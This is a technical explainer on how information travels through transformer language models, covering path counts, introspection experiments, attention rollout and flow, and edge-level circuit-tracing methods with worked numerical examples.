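Each path multiplies the embedding of "Fido" by the same two matrices in the same order. The cell at "a" therefore receives 0.685 times a single vector, and nothing in that vector shows how much each path contributed. The positions a path passes through affect only its weight. Its transformation depends on which head, if any, it uses in each layer. With 32 layers of 32 heads, there are at most 33³² − 1 transformations, or about 3.9 × 10⁴⁸, for the 2.0 × 10⁷⁸ paths in the table. MLPs can treat different positions differently, but each receives its inputs already added together.

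The weights also limit what a larger number of paths can do. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, prove a bound on how strongly a small change in one cell can affect another. For cells k layers apart, the bound is a constant to the power k, times the matching entry of the product

(I + A₁)(I + A₂) … (I + Aₖ),

where each Aₗ holds one layer's attention weights and I, the identity matrix, stands for the residual edges. Multiplying this out gives one term per path, equal to the product of the weights along it. Each row of I + Aₗ sums to 2, so the terms for all paths into a cell, from all tokens together, sum to 2ᵏ. A longer text adds paths, but they have to share the same total.

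Rubin and colleagues injected a vector into random networks at layer 6 and read the result at layer 24. Over those 18 layers, a token 10 positions back has about 8 million paths to the cell being read, while a token 266 positions back has about 8 × 10²⁶. Yet the classifier did worse at the greater distance.

Lee and Clark also give a reason to doubt that redundancy helps. A position can reduce its own attention to a token, but it cannot filter out what that token has already added to the positions in between, so they argue that redundant and irrelevant information builds up. They report that reducing attention to tokens that resemble the immediately preceding position consistently improves language modelling and retrieval. They did not test introspection, but their results do not suggest that more copies of a state make it clearer.

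Everything that arrives at a cell has to fit into one vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. If each of 10³⁰ paths delivered its own bit, almost none of those bits would fit. The experimenters recovered up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, but only after optimising it for the particular text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the limit depends on the model that decodes the vector, and that packing text this way reduces the model's abilities on other tasks. Vectors in ordinary processing probably hold far less than the limit.

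A later position can partly get around the limit of one cell by reading different tokens in different layers, but each read has limited capacity too. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) modelled attention as a channel of limited bandwidth and proved that some problems, such as deciding whether a route joins two points in a graph, need a lot of it. GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models of the time succeeded on problems that need little bandwidth but failed even on fairly small problems that need a lot, and none of these failures came from a shortage of paths.

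### Whether models use what they can read

A model may never introspect, even if its architecture permits it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for introspection in Claude models by planting concepts in their activations and asking the models about them. Anthropic first released the work in October 2025.

Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activations on "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one, adding the vector to the residual stream from just before that question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, named the concept, and stayed coherent. At the best injection strength and the best layer,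 roughly two-thirds of the way up, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same vectors did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

Because the injection continued during the reply, this test does not require the model to read earlier cells, but another of Lindsey's experiments does. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect, so the answer depended on the state of earlier cells.

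In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the K/V route more strictly. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed the vector before asking about it. Only the stored keys and values could carry the concept to the question. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a summary of janus's argument, including the formula for the number of paths, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

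The argument's content does not fully explain this jump. Accuracy was 70% with janus's argument and the more exact question, but 84% with meaningless filler text and a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the argument lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The experiment still shows that information about an earlier state can travel through K/V and change a model's answer about that state. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model's middle and upper layers contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits about which of nine concepts was present. The model never identified two of the nine, cats and bread.

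Researchers dispute what such answers reveal about the model. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main test with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. They also point out that a concept can persist in the K/V without the model recognising it, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept.

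Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question even the detection. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to distinguish this from an injected thought. A general sensitivity to odd situations, which needs no special access to internal states, would explain these results. Singh and colleagues claim only that passing the original test cannot establish such access, not that the models lack it.

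The result has also not replicated consistently. The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials under Lindsey's criteria, but it covers only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. Lederman and Mahowald detected an effect in the same model with looser criteria.

Training makes a large difference to detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Gemma 3 27B said yes about equally often with and without an injection. After post-training, it detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests from its activations raised detection to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. Much of the information was evidently available even when the model answered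 no.

Rubin and colleagues tracked the gap between available and used information during the training of OLMo 3 32B. After 8.4 billion tokens, their classifier could identify the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. They chose this setting after trying many others, and injecting at layer 6 instead of layer 0 cut the finished model's score to 37.7%. But the prompt and the architecture stayed the same throughout, so the number of paths from each sentence to the answer did not change as the model's accuracy rose from 11.1% to 89.6%.

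## Attention weights as flow: rollout and maximum flow

A path count treats an edge with an attention weight of 0.9 the same as one with a weight of 0.0001. The model computes these weights anyway, so researchers have often used them to judge which tokens matter. The simplest method ranks the tokens by the attention they receive in one layer, usually the last.

Attention weights show which cells a layer reads from, but earlier layers have already mixed information from other tokens into those cells. By layer 20, the value at "is" may be mostly about "Fido". In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer model with a two-way mask. They calculated how strongly each cell responds to a small change in each token's embedding, then expressed each response as a share of the cell's total. The token at the cell's own position had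 a median share of 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, about 30% of cells responded more to some other token than to their own. A trained linear map could still identify the original token from 93% of last-layer cells, so a cell can depend mostly on other tokens while its own remains identifiable.

### Two ways to follow the weights down

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing attention back to the input. Both start from a layer's attention matrix W, averaged over heads, in which each row sums to 1. With the residual edges included and the other matrices ignored, the layer turns a table of vectors V into WV + V, or (W + I)V. Halving this makes the rows sum to 1 again:

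A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Attention rollout treats each entry of A as the proportion of a cell's information that came from a particular cell in the layer below. The weight of a path is the product of the entries along it, and a token's score is the sum of the weights of all its paths. Multiplying the matrices A for all the layers gives these sums, just as multiplying tables of ones and zeros gave the number of paths.

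Attention flow treats the entries as capacities, like the widths of pipes. It finds the largest amount that can flow between one cell and one input token if no edge exceeds its capacity and everything that enters an intermediate cell also leaves it. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge allows, and paths that share an edge must share its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with the square of the number of tokens for rollout and with the fourth power for flow.

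Take three tokens and two layers, and let every position divide its attention equally among the positions it can read:

```
        W                      A
  1     0     0          1     0     0
  1/2   1/2   0          1/4   3/4   0
  1/3   1/3   1/3        1/6   1/6   2/3
```

Six paths lead down from the third position's top cell:

| Input token | Passes through position | Weights, top layer first | Product | Narrowest edge |
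|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/6, 1/4 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 3 | 2/3, 1/6 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/6, 3/4 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3, 1/6 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0.444 | 0.667 |

Adding the products gives rollout scores of 0.319 for token 1, 0.236 for token 2 and 0.444 for token 3. In this example, the paths to any one token share no edges, so the maximum flow to that token is the sum of the smallest edge weight on each path. This gives 0.5 for token 1, 0.333 for token 2 and 0.667 for token 3.

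The flows are larger than the rollout scores because a path loses weight at every edge in rollout, whereas only the narrowest edge limits it in attention flow. Rollout scores sum to 1 because they divide one unit among the tokens. The flows sum to 1.5 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every edge available. The top edge from the third position to itself has a capacity of 2/3, yet the three calculations send 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 through it, or 1 in total. A flow of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the token supplied half of the total.

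### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a small model with six layers and eight heads. They trained it to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They estimated each token's importance by replacing it with a blank and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared these estimates with the attention-based ones for 2,000 sentences, using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

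| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods did far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each cell still corresponds to a single token, scored 0.69, so it achieved most of the gain without following any paths.

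The advantage also depended on the model and the measure used for comparison. The last-layer correlations with input gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each embedding) were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On 100 examples from a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The DistilBERT differences mean little because the correlations vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

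### Extending flow to decoders

Abnar and Zuidema's model had no causal mask. They warned that both methods would favour early tokens in decoders, which generate text and do have a causal mask. This bias appears in the three-token example, where token 1 scores higher than token 2 even though attention is uniform. With twelve such layers instead of two, rollout would give token 1 a score of 0.944 at the third position.

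*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended attention flow to these models and proposed a correction. The correction is meant to give every token the same score, c, when every edge has capacity c. In such a grid with two or more layers, a token's uncorrected flow is c times the number of positions from that token to the last one, so the correction should divide by that number. The divisor printed in the paper is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens, m the source position and n the position being predicted. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every source, so dividing by it cannot make the scores equal.

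Metzger and colleagues found that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2, regardless of the text. The mask alone favours the first token, so this does not show how much of the preference the model learned. Changes in the flow between predictions are more informative. For example, when GPT-2 was continuing "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted heavily towards "profession" when it predicted "doctor".

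### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a payoff among players who worked together. Each player's share is the amount the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. This is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never changes the payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows are Shapley values when the players are cells in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow, but that raw attention and rollout are not. They recommended attention flow for that reason, though they acknowledged that total flow does not measure whether the prediction is correct.

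Their proof assumes that blocking one cell leaves the flow through the others in its layer unchanged. Metzger and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the flows through two cells share limited capacity further along. The three-token grid has the same problem. On its own, token 2 can receive a flow of 1/3. Once tokens 1 and 3 are in the group, they can receive all the flow from the top cell, so token 2 adds nothing. Averaging each token's contribution over the six orders in which the tokens can join the group gives Shapley values of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas the flows are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3.

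Calculating a single flow to all three tokens at once does not help, because many flows reach the maximum. In the example, the total is always 1, but token 1's share can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) report that such ties are common in practice and conclude that the 2021 scores are not well defined. They add a term to the optimisation so that it has only one solution. Metzger and colleagues instead keep a separate maximum flow for each token.

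Both repairs then define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores, which automatically makes the scores Shapley values, as Metzger and colleagues say of their own proof. But any list of numbers, including rollout scores, would be Shapley values under that definition, so having this property is no reason to prefer attention flow.

### Attention as explanation

Both methods are also subject to an older dispute about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that they generally do not. They studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer and reasoned that if attention weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

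Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently correlate with gradients, and that very different weights could give nearly the same output. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. For one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to other words, including "was", left the predicted score at 0.01.

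In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not refute it.

They tested this by training a simple network that processed each word without its context and combined the words using weights supplied from outside. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, it achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.753 with the original model's attention weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. But on a second medical task, the weights from the model trained to attend differently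 did as well as the originals, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. On some news datasets, making the original model's weights uniform barely changed its score, so attention hardly mattered there.

Brunner and colleagues proved that the problem also occurs in transformers. When a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers, infinitely many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. BERT's heads are 64 numbers wide, so with 128 tokens the weights at one position can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. Rollout and flow scores would generally change with the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too, because the proof does not show that the model's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the debate and finds no definitive theoretical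 support for either side.

### What the weights leave out

Even if attention weights are meaningful, they measure only how much of each value vector a position reads, not the vector's size or direction. In the invented example with "Fido is a", the weight on "Fido" was less than three times the weight on "a" (0.67 against 0.24), but the vector from "Fido" was more than eight times as long. Two equally weighted vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, but rollout still counts both sources as contributing. Rollout also cannot show that a token counted against a prediction, because all its numbers are zero or positive. Newer methods avoid some of these problems by computing each edge's weight from the vector it carries.

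The factor of one-half is arbitrary. It gives attention and the residual copy equal weight in every layer, although researchers can measure their actual shares. Giving the residual edge 0.9 and attention 0.1 in the three-token example changes the rollout scores from 0.319, 0.236 and 0.444 to 0.066, 0.063 and 0.871. In Abnar and Zuidema's results for layer 1, where rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, that term cut the correlation with blanking from 0.69 to 0.32.

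Averaging attention across heads can hide the heads that matter. Metzger and colleagues gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", which it rated 89% negative. Adding a smiling emoji changed the rating to 59% positive. In the averaged flow, "killer" still ranked highest among the ordinary tokens and the emoji received little, even though it had reversed the rating. Some individual heads, however, sent all their flow to the emoji.

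Depth can also make rollout less informative, a problem that Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analyse in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. When matrices whose rows sum to 1 mix information strongly enough, their product approaches a matrix with identical rows. Rollout then gives nearly the same ranking of tokens for every position. In models that predict age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth, but Biccari and colleagues point out that this pattern alone is not evidence of learning. They use rollout to describe how attention mixes information, not to explain predictions, because it omits the value matrices, normalisation and the MLPs.

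### Rollout and flow in 2025 and 2026

Rollout is still widely used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers, and researchers routinely compare new methods with it. Its results in these comparisons are uneven. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the highest-ranked tokens in five text-classification datasets and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability, where a larger fall means a better ranking.

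| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Attention flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow using attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, while flow did better on four. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients, which reflect how much each weight affects the output, improved flow on every dataset.

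Rollout can outperform last-layer attention on images. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), deleting the image regions that rollout ranked highest reduced a small vision transformer's score to 0.211, compared with 0.367 for last-layer attention (lower is better). On another dataset, MVTec, rollout again did better than last-layer attention but worse than RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes.

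On current models that handle both images and text, rollout usually does worse than most other methods. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B by deleting image and text tokens in the order each method ranked them. On four of the six benchmarks, only one method did worse than rollout, and on a fifth none did. But rollout came second on two benchmarks when they ranked only the image tokens and restored them one by one.

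The newer methods keep the idea of adding up paths but change the edges. Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, computes edge weights from the value vectors and sums over all direct and indirect paths between tokens. It ranked first on all six benchmarks. Without the indirect paths, its average score for restoring image and text tokens fell from 0.610 to 0.470.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, still use plain attention weights but rescale them so that only flow reaching the answer counts. They tested the resulting scores on school-level maths problems by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens while Qwen3-4B regenerated its reasoning. Blocking the highest-scoring tokens changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-scoring. They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with extra weight on high-scoring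 tokens, which raised its average on five maths benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4%. Picking tokens by their attention scores alone gave 41.3%. Only the ranking of tokens proved useful, though. In a 4-billion-parameter model, using the flow values directly as training weights lowered the average from 37.1% to 28.7%.

Both methods average over layers and so discard the vertical axis of the grid. Suppose "is" attends to "Fido" only in late layers, and "a" attends to "is" only in early ones. The averaged graph contains a strong path from "Fido" through "is" to "a", but no information can take that path in the grid.

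## Finding the few edges behind one prediction

Researchers can score each edge based on the vector it carries, then search down from the last cell to find a small connected set of edges that accounts for one prediction.

### One vector per head and source token

The attention step computes the halfway vector at position i by adding to the residual copy one vector, a(k, i, j) · h(j, l−1) · W(k), for every head k and source position j. If the attention weights are held fixed, each of these head vectors is a linear function of one source vector. The head vectors sum exactly to the attention block's output. At position 100, a layer with 32 heads adds 3,200 such vectors to the residual copy. Ferrando and Voita call each of the 3,200 a sub-edge.

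Layer normalisation would prevent this split because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the incoming vectors together. Researchers therefore treat the standard deviation as a constant too. The MLP is non-linear, so its output can't be split this way and is scored as a whole. Ferrando and Voita note that this generally gives MLP blocks higher scores than single heads. They suggest a separate threshold for MLPs but did not try one.

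### Scoring an edge by its closeness to the sum

Ferrando and Voita score an edge by how close its vector lies to the sum it enters. Let y be the sum and z one of the vectors that make it up, and write ‖v‖₁ for the L1 length of a vector, which is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. Then

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0),

and the importance of z is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the vectors entering the cell.

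In the invented example with "Fido is a", four vectors add up to y = (2.01, 0.85) at the third position, and y has an L1 length of 2.86.

| Edge | Vector z | Attention weight | ‖z − y‖₁ | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Fido" | (2.01, 0) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 2.01 | 0.72 |
| From "is" | (0, 0.09) | 0.09 | 2.77 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| From "a" | (0, −0.24) | 0.24 | 3.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual | (0, 1) | – | 2.16 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

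The attention from "a" to itself has a weight of 0.24 but an importance of zero, because its vector points against the sum. The residual vector overshoots the sum's second number by 0.15, so its importance is 0.85 minus that excess, or 0.70.

### Searching down from the prediction

The search needs only these scores and a threshold, τ:

1. Start with the vector at the last position after the top layer.
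2. Score every edge that enters it and keep those with an importance above τ.
3. Go to the cells where the kept edges start and score the edges that enter them.
4. Repeat until the search reaches the embeddings.

Ferrando and Voita call the result the information flow routes for that prediction. Suppose that layer 1 is the top layer in the example and that τ is 0.04, a value they used for GPT-2 small. The final sum (2.01, 2.87) combines the MLP's output (0, 2.02), which has an importance of 0.41, with the copy of the halfway vector, which has an importance of 0.59. Both exceed τ, so both edges stay. Among the edges into the halfway vector, the one from "Fido" and the residual edge pass the threshold, but the one from "is" falls below it. The routes therefore run from "Fido" and "a" to the halfway vector, and from there to the final sum both through the MLP and around it.

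Each edge has to pass the threshold only at the cell it enters. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, so long chains of weak links end up with scores near zero. The threshold method would keep a chain of ten edges with an importance of 0.05 each, although their product is about 10⁻¹³.

### The first tests

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by patching, which replaces a model's internal values with values from another prompt. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but several other heads appeared in nearly every route. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita took how often each head appeared on IOI prompts and subtracted how often it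 appeared on prompts with three different names. The extra heads evidently perform general functions used for any sentence of this kind.

The second task was to continue sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. For contrast, the original patching study had used prompts with "01" in place of "32". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were active on those prompts but far less active on prompts with "00". They concluded that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast a researcher chooses. But a head can be equally active on two prompts and still write different information, which patching would detect, so their evidence does not show that "01" was a bad choice.

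Speed was the other claimed advantage. Finding the routes for a batch of 50 IOI prompts took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. The 8-minute figure came from the ACDC paper, so the two methods were not timed side by side. The comparison is also dated, because newer methods use gradients to approximate the effect of patching every edge, which takes only a few passes.

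The method's more lasting advantage is that it works on any text without a contrasting prompt. Ferrando and Voita scored the heads of Llama 2 7B on ordinary web text, code, several languages and arithmetic. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring on web text. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced routes for factual sentences through 40 training checkpoints of OLMo-7B and the finished model. They judged that other circuit-finding methods would need too much compute at that scale. The number of attention heads that regularly appeared in the routes rose from 113 of 1,024 at the first checkpoint to 423 at the end of training.

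### How few edges are enough?

A threshold gives one set of edges per prediction. Kervadec and colleagues instead fixed the number of edges in advance and asked how well the best set of that size could reproduce the model's output. Finding the best set is intractable, so their s-Trace method approximates it with a greedy search, where s is the maximum share of edges kept.

An edge's score is its share of the total length entering the cell:

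score(z) = ‖z‖₁ / (sum of ‖z′‖₁ over all vectors z′ entering the cell).

For the four vectors in the table above, the scores are 0.60 for "Fido", 0.03 for "is", 0.07 for the attention from "a" to itself and 0.30 for the residual edge. The scores no longer depend on direction, so the vector that points against the sum now counts.

The search starts with a list of candidate edges, containing only those that enter the last cell. It adds the highest-scoring candidate to the trace. If that edge starts at a new cell, the search adds all the edges entering that cell to the list. It repeats this until its budget runs out, and may go deep at one position before returning to a higher layer. To test a trace, the researchers ran the model again with every other edge set to zero. They measured the error as the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions, which is half the sum of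 the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Kervadec and colleagues applied this to 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words, at 26 trace sizes. The error was high with less than 0.01% of the edges and fell steeply between 0.01% and 1%. About 0.1% was enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and about 1% recovered the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Beyond 1%, each further gain required many more edges.

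For a text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads, the graph has 1,271,053 edges, so 0.1% is about 1,270, or 40 per layer. In traces of this size, roughly half the edges were attention edges, 30% were residual and 20% were MLP. If the same mix held for the 50-token text, the trace would include about one in six MLP edges but only one in 2,000 attention edges.

A fair random baseline has to allow for this imbalance, because a purely random choice would consist almost entirely of attention edges. The baseline therefore took residual and MLP edges first, then chose attention edges at random. The s-Trace had a lower error than this baseline at every size. In the reverse test, the researchers removed the trace's attention and MLP edges and kept everything else. Removing fewer than 0.01% of the edges had little effect, but removing more quickly made the error very high.

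The smallest traces lay almost entirely in the last layers because the search starts at the top. At 0.1%, however, the first half of the layers contributed about 80% of the edges in Qwen3-14B, and the later layers' share rose only as the traces grew. This early-layer core was also fairly stable. In the same model, the most frequent 20% of components accounted for 80% of the edges across all texts.

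The 0.1% figure is more reliable than the location of the core. The reduced model produced the full model's top prediction, and a better search could only lower the figure. But the scoring may favour early layers, because an update of a given length scores lower where the residual vector is longer, and residual vectors tend to lengthen with depth. A different set of about the same size, with more edges from later layers, might produce the same prediction.

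Some predictions needed more edges than others. For each text, Kervadec and colleagues summarised the error across all trace sizes in one number, which they call computation density. Density correlated weakly with the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.37 across models and an average of 0.22. It was lower when the most likely token was a common word, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.22. Texts with high density in one model tended to have high density in others, with a moderate average correlation of 0.52. The link with uncertainty may partly reflect the test, since one dominant probability is easier to reproduce than many small ones.

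### Attention weight times value size

Another score that takes little compute to calculate is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. In *Attention as a Routing Graph*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) start at the answer position and keep the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges. They then repeat this from the tokens where those edges begin, for four steps in total. They exclude attention from a token to itself and attention to the start marker, which often receives a lot of attention regardless of the text.

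They then set the chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the remaining ones, and measured how far the score for the right answer fell. For comparison, they removed ten random sets of edges, each the same size as the chosen set. The tasks were IOI and induction. In induction, the model has to continue a repeated pattern such as "The cat sat. The cat". A prompt counted as a failure if removing the chosen edges lowered the score no more than removing the random ones.

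| Task | Model | Edges removed | Fall, chosen edges | Fall, random edges | Failures in 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia 410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI | Pythia 410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

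The differences are large, but the control is weak because most attention edges have weights close to zero, so removing a random set barely affects the model. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that random sets carrying as much attention as the chosen ones would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. Including the value's length worked only slightly better than using the attention weight alone.

The search also uses token positions rather than cells as its nodes, and the paper describes no rule that each step back must lead to a lower layer. Some of the chains it finds may therefore be impossible in the grid, even if their individual edges matter.

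### Why a large vector may not matter

All these scores are local, meaning they depend only on the vectors entering one cell and not on what later layers do with the result. For example, the edge from "Fido" has an importance of 0.72 whether or not an MLP follows. Suppose there is no MLP, and the score for "dog" is the second number of the halfway vector (2.01, 0.85). Removing the vector from "Fido" would leave that score at 0.85. With the MLP from the original example, which uses the first number, removing the same vector would cut the second number from 2.87 to 0.85.

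Cancellation causes another problem. If the vectors (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 0.5) enter a cell, their sum is (1, 0.5). The formula based on closeness gives the first two an importance of 0, because each lies too far from the sum, and gives the third an importance of 1. The score based on length gives the three vectors 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05. Neither result shows which vectors the output depends on.

Real models contain large vectors that carry little information about the text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few tokens have extremely large activations, which normalisation turns into nearly constant vectors that function like extra parameters. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) found a similar pattern with a method that traces credit back from one chosen output token. Components in GPT-2 small's first layer received high credit both on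 IOI prompts and on control prompts where no name repeats. In the next few layers, components of the known IOI circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Comparing the two sets of prompts showed that the first layer's high credit was not specific to IOI, but many texts have no suitable control.

Chen and colleagues also showed that scores ignoring the output token cannot explain why a model chose one name over another. On prompts with three different names, information flow routes gave one name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting itself and for predicting another of the names.

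Measuring each component's direct effect on the output does not solve the problem either. In the model studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), this measure gave the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components changed 32% of predictions when they came from the later half and 29% when they came from the earlier half. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a sharper mismatch in a model whose layers choose how much to read from each earlier stage. The MLPs gave the token embeddings less than half the weight they gave their largest source, but cutting off the embeddings did about five times as much damage as cutting off that source.

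### A benchmark and the replies

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly. They built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and gave every edge outside each circuit its value from a contrasting prompt. They then measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's and averaged this distance over all sizes, with 0 being a perfect match. The results for IOI include EAP-IG-inputs, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge.

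| Model | Random edges | Information flow routes | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

On Gemma and Llama, the routes scored no better than about 0.75, which is what a method scores if its circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the edges. The routes beat random edges in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, and EAP-IG-inputs beat the routes in all 11. In June 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still listed EAP-IG-inputs as the best method on average on this benchmark.

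The test puts the routes at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues adapted the method to the component graph, which merges all token positions. Under their measure, including an edge that carries the same vector on both prompts also doesn't improve the score, but information flow routes include such general-purpose edges by design. On a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the researchers could check the ranking of edges directly. There, the routes and EAP-IG-inputs both scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and assigning random scores to edges gave 0.44.

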